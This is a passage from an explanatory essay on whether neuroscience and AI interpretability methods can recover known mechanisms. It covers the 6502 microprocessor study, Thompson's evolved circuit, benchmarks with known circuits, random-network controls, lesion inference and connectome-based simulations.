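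The brain might therefore have no such diagram. If so, a method could describe the brain correctly without producing one. One can reply that Jonas and Kording wanted more than a diagram. They wanted to know how small elements produce computation, and their results did not explain this in any form. Zador told Science News that neuroscience has the same gap, because researchers can assign functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

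Some less demanding standards are clearly too weak. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) starts with the ability to simulate a system's inputs and outputs. The reconstructed 6502 met that standard before anyone applied neuroscience methods to it. Artificial neural networks meet it too, but the paper cites Gao and Ganguli's observation that most machine learning researchers would readily accept that they don't understand these networks. As its title suggests, the paper looks for a definition based on interventions instead.

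*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, distinguishes between finding internal variables that track the world or the animal's behaviour, changing those variables to steer the behaviour, and giving a thorough account of how the system produces an outcome. Neuroscientists have managed some of the first two. They have found neurons that respond to a particular celebrity, erased specific memories in animals, and predicted an animal's path from its brain activity. The essay calls these results modest but still more impressive than anything the methods found in the chip. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the methods, although none of these results explains how a brain does what it does.

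### Is a brain any easier than a chip?

In Science News, Sejnowski objected to comparing the brain with a microprocessor. A brain can respond differently to the same situation, while a computer is meant to respond identically every time. When one of the brain's circuits malfunctions, others can compensate. Learning constantly changes the brain's connections. Evolution also shaped the brain over millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications.

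Jonas and Kording concede most of these differences and add a few. Brains are much slower than the chip but do far more in parallel, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor.

However, a difference only weakens the argument if it makes the brain easier for these methods, and several of these make it harder. Variability adds noise to every recording. If another circuit takes over after a lesion, the experimenter sees no effect and may wrongly conclude that the damaged part did nothing. (Not every neuron has a backup. Jonas and Kording mention that destroying a single neuron can markedly change the behaviour of a fly or a small worm.)

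Benster thinks that lesions may nonetheless reveal more in brains, because they tend to change behaviour subtly, while a damaged computer either crashes or runs. For example, destroying an area thought to be important for swimming made zebrafish larvae swim more often. But the contrast comes partly from how Jonas and Kording scored their lesions, since they would have counted a damaged chip as working normally even if it drew the first frame in the wrong colours.

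Sejnowski's point about software is harder to answer. The 6502 runs software that is separate from its hardware, but he says that in the brain the software is the hardware. The SelfAwarePatterns reply to Jonas and Kording adds that damage to a specific brain region very often removes a specific ability, which would be unexpected if the brain were a general-purpose computer.

One reader of that blog imagined an ordinary computer running an artificial neural network that recognises cats. The same circuits calculate each unit of the network in turn, so damage to one transistor could affect every unit. The reader suggested that the biological equivalent would be removing a gene from every neuron. To imitate the loss of one neuron, an experimenter should remove one unit of the network.

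According to the blog, Jonas replies that nobody can rule out a large software layer in the brain too. That is true but not very persuasive, since it is only a possibility and more than a century of evidence from brain injuries counts against it. A better answer is his and Kording's point that locating a function is only a first step towards understanding it. So the software objection is a good reason to expect brain lesions to be less misleading than chip lesions, but a much weaker reason to expect them to reveal how a region computes.

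That leaves evolution. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* suggests why these methods might work better on an evolved or trained system than on a designed one. Engineers build each level of a computer so that people working on other levels can ignore its inner workings. Someone who designs transistors doesn't need to think about video games, so it isn't surprising that a transistor's activity reveals little about a game. Brains and trained networks don't have this separation. They change gradually according to how well the whole system performs, which may tie the activity of their parts more closely to the outside world.

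As evidence, the essay points out that interpretability researchers use much the same methods as neuroscientists and find far more interpretable patterns in networks than Jonas and Kording found in the chip. The author offers the explanation as a guess. The comparison is also imperfect. Jonas and Kording did find transistors that seemed to respond to brightness, and discounted them only because they knew how the chip worked. A researcher without that knowledge might have reported them as a success.

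### Thompson's evolved circuit

Comparing a chip with a brain mixes up two differences, whether the system was designed or evolved and whether it is electronic or alive. Adrian Thompson's experiment at the University of Sussex helps to separate them because it produced an electronic circuit that nobody designed.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a 10-by-10-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset. A string of 1,800 binary digits determined what each of the 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours.

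The task was to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock or external components to time the waves, but Thompson allowed neither. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while the waves take up to a millisecond to repeat.

He began with 50 random strings. He loaded each one into the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and gave it a score. Leaving aside some calibration constants,

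score ∝ | *V*₁ − *V*₁₀ |

where *V*₁ and *V*₁₀ are the average outputs during the 1 and 10 kilohertz tones. Only the size of the difference counted, so a circuit could use the high voltage for either tone. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of the current strings, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be parents, and each had an average of 2.7 random changes.

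At first, none of the circuits could do the task at all. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best one appeared to do it perfectly.

Thompson then carried out what was in effect a lesion study. He fixed ("clamped") the output of cells at a constant value and looked for the largest set he could clamp without harming the circuit's performance. This left 32 cells unclamped, some of which had no connection through which they could affect the output. Clamping one of these badly disrupted the circuit, even though the value it calculated was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetically.

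Some other cells had effects so small that his automatic tests missed them, but clamping all of them together did noticeable harm. An experimenter who disabled one part at a time, as Jonas and Kording did, could easily have concluded that none of these cells mattered.

A wiring diagram is therefore not enough to explain this circuit. A wiring diagram was enough to simulate the 6502 because engineers design digital chips so that stray physical effects don't influence the result. Thompson's circuit evolved without that constraint. Warming the chip with a light bulb, or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows, shifted the frequencies that the circuit could separate. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to restore perfect performance.

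Later investigators explained much of the circuit but not all of it. They assumed, provisionally, that the cells worked as ordinary logic gates, although evolution had been free to use them in other ways. This implied that most of the circuit should stop switching within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and their measurements agreed. The chip's power consumption fell to its idle level, and they found no activity in any of the loops they checked. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, the output correctly showed whether the pulse had been long or short, so something had registered the pulse's length while the circuit appeared inactive.

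The investigators worked out that once a pulse ends, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate, and the first moments of this oscillation depend on the pulse's length. Two other parts turn that difference into a steady output. This also explained the unconnected cells, which lie on or next to the paths between these parts. Clamping them apparently alters the tiny delays in the signals, and changing the delays in a simulation had a similar effect.

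But the investigators never found out what registered the pulse's length. They guessed that some stray electrical charge slowly built up or drained away during the pulse. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. They could still conclude, usefully for an engineer, that the circuit is very unlikely to start malfunctioning after a long period of normal operation, because each high half of the input wave returns the whole circuit to a fixed state.

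This case offers little support for the hope that evolved systems will be easier to explain. The circuit had only 100 cells and one simple task, yet it was not fully explained. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell also found it difficult to establish exactly how their evolved electronic oscillators worked. These circuits may be extreme examples, though. Thompson tested his only in the conditions of one laboratory, while animals have to cope with changing conditions, so brains may rely less on such delicate effects.

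However, the investigators made their progress with methods a neuroscientist would recognise. They disabled parts, recorded internal signals and gave the circuit unusual inputs. They learned more from these methods than Jonas and Kording did, partly because they used each result to decide what to try next and could compare the results with a theory, digital logic. They also had saved copies of the circuit's ancestors, and got an important clue from the earliest one that responded to frequency. After a pulse, it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length.

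### Knowing what an adder is

The Visual6502 team had already reverse engineered the chip as far as its netlist, and they knew from the start what a transistor was and how the layers of a chip form one. Jonas and Kording point out that this made the work easier than it would be for a brain, because neurons are much more complex than transistors and don't respond to their inputs in a fixed way. Explaining the chip from its netlist also requires knowing about binary numbers, registers and adders.

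*The Giant Hippocampus* concludes that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures play which computational roles. Jonas and Kording come close to saying this themselves when they write that if they had some way to hypothesise the right structure, testing it would be reasonably easy. Jonas told Science News that the results should warn people against collecting large datasets without theories that the data could support or refute.

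This suggests that the problem is a lack of theory rather than the methods themselves. An experimenter who knows about carrying can use a lesion to show that a transistor handles the carry, while one who doesn't may use the same method and decide that the transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording end by saying that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor but would not "given the approaches they are currently taking". That seems right if an approach includes the theory, or lack of one, behind an experiment, but it would be wrong to conclude that lesions and recordings are useless.

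Telling neuroscientists to start with a theory doesn't help them much. Anyone can look up adders in a textbook, but no textbook lists the brain's equivalents. Jonas and Kording note that large-scale theories of the brain already exist, but that the number of possible models is enormous and the data are limited. Someone may guess the right model and confirm it through experiments if the brain is simple, but they warn that this process may never arrive at an answer if it isn't.

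A theory can also mislead. Someone certain that Thompson's circuit was purely digital would have had no reason to examine the unconnected cells.

### From verdict to test bench

Later researchers have often cited the study as a reason to test their methods. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) asks whether a tinnitus researcher could understand a microprocessor. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends that tinnitus researchers test their methods, and even their theories, on fully known systems, including trivial ones. It notes that AI researchers already test new methods on standard datasets. HackSpace's *how is your brain like a microprocessor* suggests that neurobiologists should work with people who reverse engineer hardware. Jonas told Communications of the ACM that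 he hoped to extend the analysis to much larger processor designs.

Jonas and Kording describe the processor as a sieve, because ideas that are good for understanding the brain should also help with a processor. This is too strict a rule for rejecting methods. If chips reveal so little because engineers separate their levels, a method could fail on a chip and still work on a brain.

The study is much more convincing as a check on particular inferences. The chip produced tuning curves, rhythms and a power law that looked like a brain's, but the usual interpretations of them are wrong for the chip. Neuroscientists who rely on the same kind of evidence therefore need another reason to think their interpretation holds for brains. This is true however different chips and brains are, because a single counterexample shows that an inference isn't reliable in general.

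The broader prediction that these methods will not be enough to understand the brain is plausible, but testing them on one designed chip can't establish it. A more relevant test would use a system that developed through gradual adjustment, as the brain did, but whose mechanism researchers already know.

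## Do interpretability methods find the right answer when it is known?

Jonas and Kording mentioned that researchers were also trying to reverse engineer artificial neural networks. In 2023, Lindsay and Bau proposed that neuroscientists test their methods on such networks. An ordinary trained network makes a poor test because nobody knows its mechanism in advance. Researchers have therefore built networks around known algorithms and checked whether interpretability methods find them. They have also applied the methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, to see whether the methods still produce apparent discoveries.

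### Writing the algorithm first

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) described Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Steps that process each input position separately become ordinary layers, and steps that combine information from several positions become attention.

One of their programs calculates, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are x. Given "xacx", an ordinary layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. Attention then averages the marks up to each position, so the result at the last letter is 2/4. The compiler reserves a separate place in the activations for each variable, so researchers know where the marks and averages are and can check whether a method finds them.

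Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and that none of its features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues themselves consider a test on compiled networks a minimum bar, not a full validation.

The researchers tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to compress their variables into fewer numbers. The network that looks for x originally used 14 numbers per position, but worked about as well with six. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its activations changed, even though the training penalised any departure from the original layers' outputs. The average similarity between each layer's output before and after compression was only about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that the two point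 in the same direction. The compressed network seemed to store the position each item should move to as a single quantity, while the original program had a separate place for every possible position. The program was therefore no longer an exact account of the network, so the researchers no longer had the known answer they started with.

### Training a network to follow a known algorithm

Gupta and colleagues found a way to train networks without losing the known answer. Their method uses interchange interventions, which involve running a network on one input but replacing some of its activations with those from another input.

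*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with an algorithm for addition that has a variable for the carry. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Using that 0 as the carry for 17 + 25 changes the algorithm's answer to 32, because the tens digits add up to 3 and nothing is carried over. If part of a network represents the carry, replacing its activations for 17 + 25 with those for 30 + 47 should change the network's answer to 32 too.

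Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of an algorithm to a part of a network and trained the network to match the algorithm after they swapped activations in those parts. Parts with no assigned step could still contribute to the output, so the researchers also swapped activations there and penalised the network if its output changed. They continued training until the network passed both kinds of test perfectly on held-out inputs. Some unassigned parts had large effects on the output without the penalty for output changes, but little effect with it.

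The collection contains 86 small transformers. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". In its algorithm, one step detects the name that occurs twice, another passes this on, and a third raises the score of every name except that one. The other 85 follow short programs like those Lindner and colleagues compiled.

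Gupta and colleagues ran five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. Each method in effect ranks a network's connections by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The researchers scored each ranking by the probability that it places a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

ACDC, a method that intervenes directly on a network's connections, outperformed subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the network it can switch off (*p* ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found the two about equally good, so knowing the right answers helped to tell them apart. Edge attribution patching uses the network's gradients to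 estimate the effect of removing each connection, which is much faster than actually removing each one. It did poorly, but a version using integrated gradients, which takes the gradients at several points, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

### Known circuits beside ordinary language models

Mueller and colleagues included one network of this kind in a larger benchmark, together with four ordinary language models that have between 117 million and 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true circuits in the ordinary models, so the researchers measured how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when they replace everything outside it:

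faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)]

Here *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer over the answer that would be right for a paired input, such as the same sentence with different names. "Nothing" means the researchers have replaced every part. Suppose *m* is 5 for the whole model, −3 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then (3 + 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.75. The researchers calculated this for circuits of many sizes and reported the average distance from 1, so a lower figure is better.

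These are some of the results for the task with the two names:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, replacing with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gradient estimate, replacing with activations from the paired input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
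| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients did well in all three columns. The other methods show why faithfulness is a risky substitute for a known answer. Replacing each connection in turn gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small, but it ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than a random ranking did. Mueller and colleagues note that this method is so slow that they gave it fewer examples, and that it may miss what several connections do together because it tests them separately. Information flow routes, which looks for similar activations without intervening, did reasonably well on the known circuit but was barely better than random in Qwen-2.5. A good score for faithfulness therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on a known circuit, or the reverse. The comparison can't show which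 score is more reliable, because the networks are different and only one of them has a known circuit.

The benchmark's other half tests whether methods can find a particular variable inside a model. Researchers propose an algorithm, look for activations that match one of its variables, and test the match with interchange interventions. For multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. The best method uses the proposed algorithm to learn where the variable is. It predicted the effect of swapping the position in about 77% of cases, on average across the layers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. Selecting ordinary units achieved 63%, and selecting features from a sparse autoencoder achieved 51%. Mueller and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary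 units for finding variables specified beforehand.

For addition, no method found convincing evidence of a carry. The best method averaged 54% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, and the results in Gemma-2 were no better than chance. The methods may have failed, or these models may have no carry variable, in which case low scores on this half of the benchmark would be correct. The second explanation is plausible because Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add by the method taught at school.

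Other researchers soon improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants found better circuits by combining several methods or by discarding parts whose contribution to the model's behaviour was unstable. Entrants looking for variables did substantially better with non-linear methods, which can match a variable to more complicated patterns than a direction in the activations.

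### Networks that have learned nothing

A method can also fail by finding something that isn't there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, for example, testing 1,000 places with no real effect would produce about 50 false positives on average.

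*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its main experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, researchers often take this as evidence that the network has learned the property. The paper proposes running the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights, and calculating

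*p* = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine do, *p* is 10/101, or about 0.1, which is not significant by the usual standard.

In the first experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They did far better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. When the task was identifying parts of speech, probes on BERT did significantly better than those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

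A probe can do so well on a network with random weights because each word still has its own list of numbers, and much of that information survives the random layers. The probe can therefore learn that "awful" usually means a bad review, or that a certain word is usually a noun, even though the network was never trained. If we compare a probe only with guessing, we credit the network with information that was already in the words, though BERT may still have learned something about sentiment or grammar.

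In a third experiment, training had a real effect, but a smaller one than comparison with guesswork would suggest. The experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produced in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the later layers were random. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the activations after the random layers still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the network they did clearly better than the random layers.

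*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check on sparse autoencoders, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the trained network, on the same network before training, and on versions with weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size. They also tested a control in which a word received new random numbers every time it occurred.

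They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from the text that activated it, then used the explanation to predict which words in other examples would activate the feature. If the predictions were accurate, the feature counted as interpretable. In many cases the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. The difference between the random networks and the control suggests that many features in the random networks just responded to particular words.

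Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In the random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one or a few words. So the autoencoders did find different kinds of features in trained networks, but the usual scores barely reflected the difference. A high score shows that someone can describe a feature, but it doesn't show that the network learned the feature or uses it.

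The same check would be useful for the non-linear methods that did well in the shared task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that sufficiently flexible methods can match an algorithm to a network that doesn't implement it, even one with random weights. The scores may have improved because the methods are better, because they are more flexible, or both.

### What removing a part can show

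Most methods for finding circuits remove parts of a network or estimate what removing them would do. Neuroscientists have relied on lesions for much longer, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this experience to separate several claims that are easy to confuse.

A system may represent information without using it. Experimenters can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models can also encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it found. To test whether the model uses it, Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change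 as expected. Lindsey and colleagues did this by replacing a model's representation of Texas with its representation of California, and the model then answered "Sacramento".

Similar caution applies to units that respond selectively to one kind of input. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Morcos and colleagues that a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. The transistors that seemed to respond to brightness were misleading in the same way. But selective units can matter, since Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that changing units with a recognisable meaning affected what the network produced.

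If removing a part changes the behaviour, the part is causally relevant, but its causal role, meaning what it does, is still unclear because several roles could explain the same effect. In the earlier example, the transistor whose removal stopped *Donkey Kong* was causally relevant to the game, but its role was to check one digit of an instruction. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a part performs, then predict which later quantities should change if they disturb it and which should not.

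Removing a part can also misrepresent how much it contributes. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda reported that when they removed an attention head (one of several units in a layer that move information between positions), later parts of the network partly compensated, to a degree that varied between inputs. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 1 point normally but 2.5 when the first head is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the score from 4 to 2.5, a drop of 1.5, which is only half of what that head had been contributing. If the later head compensated fully, the score would not change, and the first head would appear to contribute nothing.

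Temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches made it seem more necessary than it was, whereas compensation in a network makes a head seem less important. The silencing immediately disrupted the birds' singing, but after permanent damage to the same region, their singing got worse only for a while and then recovered. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing disrupts circuits further along, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does. The birds needed time to recover, while the network compensates on the same input, with the same weights. In both cases the result depends on how the rest of the system responds to the loss.

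The result also depends on what experimenters put in place of the part they remove. When Gupta and colleagues checked their networks by replacing activations with averages, only parts of the intended circuits affected the output. When they used zeros instead, parts outside those circuits affected it too. This might mean that the networks don't fully follow the intended algorithms, but many researchers consider zeros unreliable. Like a transistor stuck on instead of off, a part set to zero can send the rest of the system a signal it would not normally receive.

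Even knowing every part's role may not show how the parts are organised. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a planning area in its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. Li and colleagues reported in 2016 that when they briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait was over. This suggests that either side can maintain the activity and use it to restore the other's, which experiments on one side alone would not have revealed.

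A perfect benchmark score on a known circuit would mean that a method had found the right connections, which Jonas and Kording had for the 6502 from the start. It would not establish what each part computes. The interchange interventions that Mueller and colleagues use come closer to testing what a part does, but researchers must first guess what that is.

### From small networks to large ones

Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in these networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This is plausible but not certain, because gradient-based methods may have failed on these networks due to their unusually small gradients, and might do better on ordinary networks. The gradients may be small because the team trained the networks until they matched their algorithms perfectly. The simple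 gradient estimate that did poorly on the 16 networks scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on the known circuit in the later benchmark.

There is some evidence that the constructed networks are realistic for their size. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary networks, and when the researchers removed everything ACDC had rejected, the effect on accuracy was closer to that seen in ordinary networks than in compiled ones. But each constructed network performs only one task, while a language model performs many with the same weights. The constructed networks also have too few features to show superposition. For these reasons, Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders.

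In one case from the work on random networks, success on a small network did not carry over to larger ones. According to Heap and colleagues, earlier researchers had found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also found a gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Anyone who had validated the scores on one-layer networks would have trusted them too much on a model with billions of parameters.

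Some methods also require too much computation to use on large models. Mueller and colleagues could not replace each connection in turn in their largest models for this reason, so they used approximations there. In a large model, researchers may be unable to check an approximation against the exact calculation it replaces.

A known circuit is also known only at the level of detail its builders chose. In the constructed networks, the steps of the algorithm correspond to whole attention heads and layers. A method that described the same network in smaller units might be accurate but hard to score. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. They argue that the best division depends on the researchers' goal, such as controlling the network or detecting deception. On that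 view, a benchmark tests whether a method finds one useful description, and a method that misses it could still find another.

A good result on small constructed networks is therefore a reason to try a method on large ones, but not enough to trust what it finds there. Researchers can, however, run the comparison with random weights on the large network itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this requires no retraining and that 20 random versions are enough to reach significance, since 1/21 is just under 0.05. It also calls the comparison a low bar. The comparison can expose a finding that has nothing to do with what the network learned, but a finding that passes may still explain what it learned incorrectly.

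## What can be done with a network's weights that cannot be done with a brain?

Researchers can easily compare a trained network with random versions of itself because they can copy it and overwrite its weights, which nobody can do with a brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah (2021) listed six advantages that he thought made his job much easier than a neuroscientist's, and urged his colleagues to exploit them as ruthlessly as they could. He was thinking of networks that recognise images, especially InceptionV1. Since then, many interpretability researchers have turned to language models, biologists have mapped and recorded far more of the nervous system, and some of the advantages have held up better than others.

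### Recording every unit

Researchers can record every unit in a network on as many inputs as they like. Olah noted that people in his field often used recordings of every unit's response to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, the units don't tire, and researchers can return to the same units to measure something they missed.

The MICrONS project on the mouse visual cortex shows how far biologists have come. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of about 75,000 neurons in one awake mouse as it watched videos. The mouse was genetically modified so that its neurons glowed more brightly when their calcium levels rose, as they do when a neuron fires. The team could not record all the neurons at once, so it made 14 recordings over about a week, each of a different part of the tissue and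 each with about 84 minutes of video. Neurons don't respond identically every time, so the team also repeated one minute of film ten times in each recording to see how reliable the responses were, which would have been unnecessary with a network.

In a much smaller animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*, biologists can record nearly every neuron in the head. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) recorded 186 of the 188. They needed 113 worms, had to hold each one still, and could record it for at most 40 minutes.

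This advantage has held for language models, since anyone with the weights can save every activation for any text. But the recordings are hard to interpret because units in these models are often polysemantic. Better recordings of brains would probably be hard to interpret for the same reason. According to the Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, neurons also typically encode several concepts in superposition, and the institute's researchers have built sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts.

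### Having the weights

A connectome shows which neurons connect to which. Olah pointed out that even a complete one would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. In an artificial neural network, researchers can look up both in the weights.

Biologists published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of *C. elegans* in 1986. The next complete connectome of an adult animal's brain, that of a female fruit fly, was published in 2024. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) started from electron microscope images of thin slices of the brain. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice and located the synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another, and researchers and volunteers then corrected the tracing. The connectome contains 54.5 million of the brain's roughly 130 million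 synapses.

The MICrONS team mapped the wiring of the same piece of cortex whose activity it had recorded. It cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, with people working in shifts around the clock for 12 days in case the machine lost any. Five microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices. In 1979 Francis Crick said it was no use asking for things like the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae and colleagues have come close to producing this, although people have so far corrected the tracing of only some of the neurons.

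| Nervous system mapped | Cells | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | about 300 neurons | about 10,000 |
| Newly hatched fruit fly larva | about 3,000 neurons | about 500,000 |
| Brain of an adult fruit fly | 139,255 neurons | 54.5 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | over 200,000 cells | about 500 million |

These maps do contain some information about connection strength. Two neurons often share many synapses, and biologists can use their number as a rough substitute for a weight. Software can also predict from the images which chemical a neuron releases, which suggests whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

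Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this information to simulate about 127,000 neurons of the fly's brain. Each model neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards its resting level. When neuron *i* fires, the voltage of each neuron *j* that it connects to changes by

change in voltage = ± *W* × (number of synapses from *i* to *j*)

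The sign is positive if *i* is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. If *W* were 0.2 millivolts, an excitatory neuron with 30 synapses onto another would raise the other's voltage by 6 millivolts. When a neuron's voltage reaches a threshold, it fires and its voltage resets. Shiu and colleagues took everything else from earlier measurements and models, so *W*, the effect of a single synapse, was the only number they were free to adjust.

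The researchers tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest section. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the response depended on the details of the wiring.

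The researchers then used the model to predict what would happen if they activated each of 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and ten of them did make flies extend the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 types would have no effect, but four of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That percentage somewhat overstates how well the model did, because only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right 87% of the time. It is more impressive that ten of the 11 positive predictions were right.

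A type of neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but the model doesn't reproduce this effect. Phantom appears to inhibit another inhibitory neuron, which would release a third neuron to activate MN9. In the model, however, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting one that is already silent changes nothing. Real neurons often fire without input from others, and a wiring diagram doesn't record how much.

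### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Randi and colleagues tested the worm's wiring diagram more broadly by measuring how activity spreads from one neuron to another. They stimulated a single neuron with light every 30 seconds and watched how the others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By strict statistical criteria, 1,310 pairs (6%) showed a reliable response.

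They compared these measurements with a simulation based on the connectome. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, as one would expect. But many directly connected pairs showed no response, while some pairs responded strongly even though the simulation predicted almost nothing. The researchers measured the overall agreement by

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

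A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below zero.

To test whether missing weights explained this, the researchers chose the strength and sign of every existing connection to best fit their measurements. The agreement improved but was still poor. Some of the worm's signals must therefore travel by routes that the diagram does not show. A neuron can release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect neurons it doesn't touch. Mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this signalling had fewer responding pairs, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better.

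The poor agreement in the worm and the good predictions in the fly are compatible. Shiu and colleagues mostly predicted whether one motor neuron would fire at all, in a circuit that biologists already knew well. They warned that their predicted firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in every pair they measured. A connectome seems much better at showing which neurons could be involved in a behaviour than at showing how much each one contributes.

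Randi and colleagues list other things anatomy leaves unclear. Many neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory chemicals, so the sign of a connection may be uncertain. The timing of signals is uncertain too, and connections change with learning and with the animal's state. *In Silico* adds that neurons differ in their ion channels, the pores that control how a neuron's voltage responds to its inputs. A model built only from connectivity may therefore be severely limited.

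### Similar rhythms from different circuits

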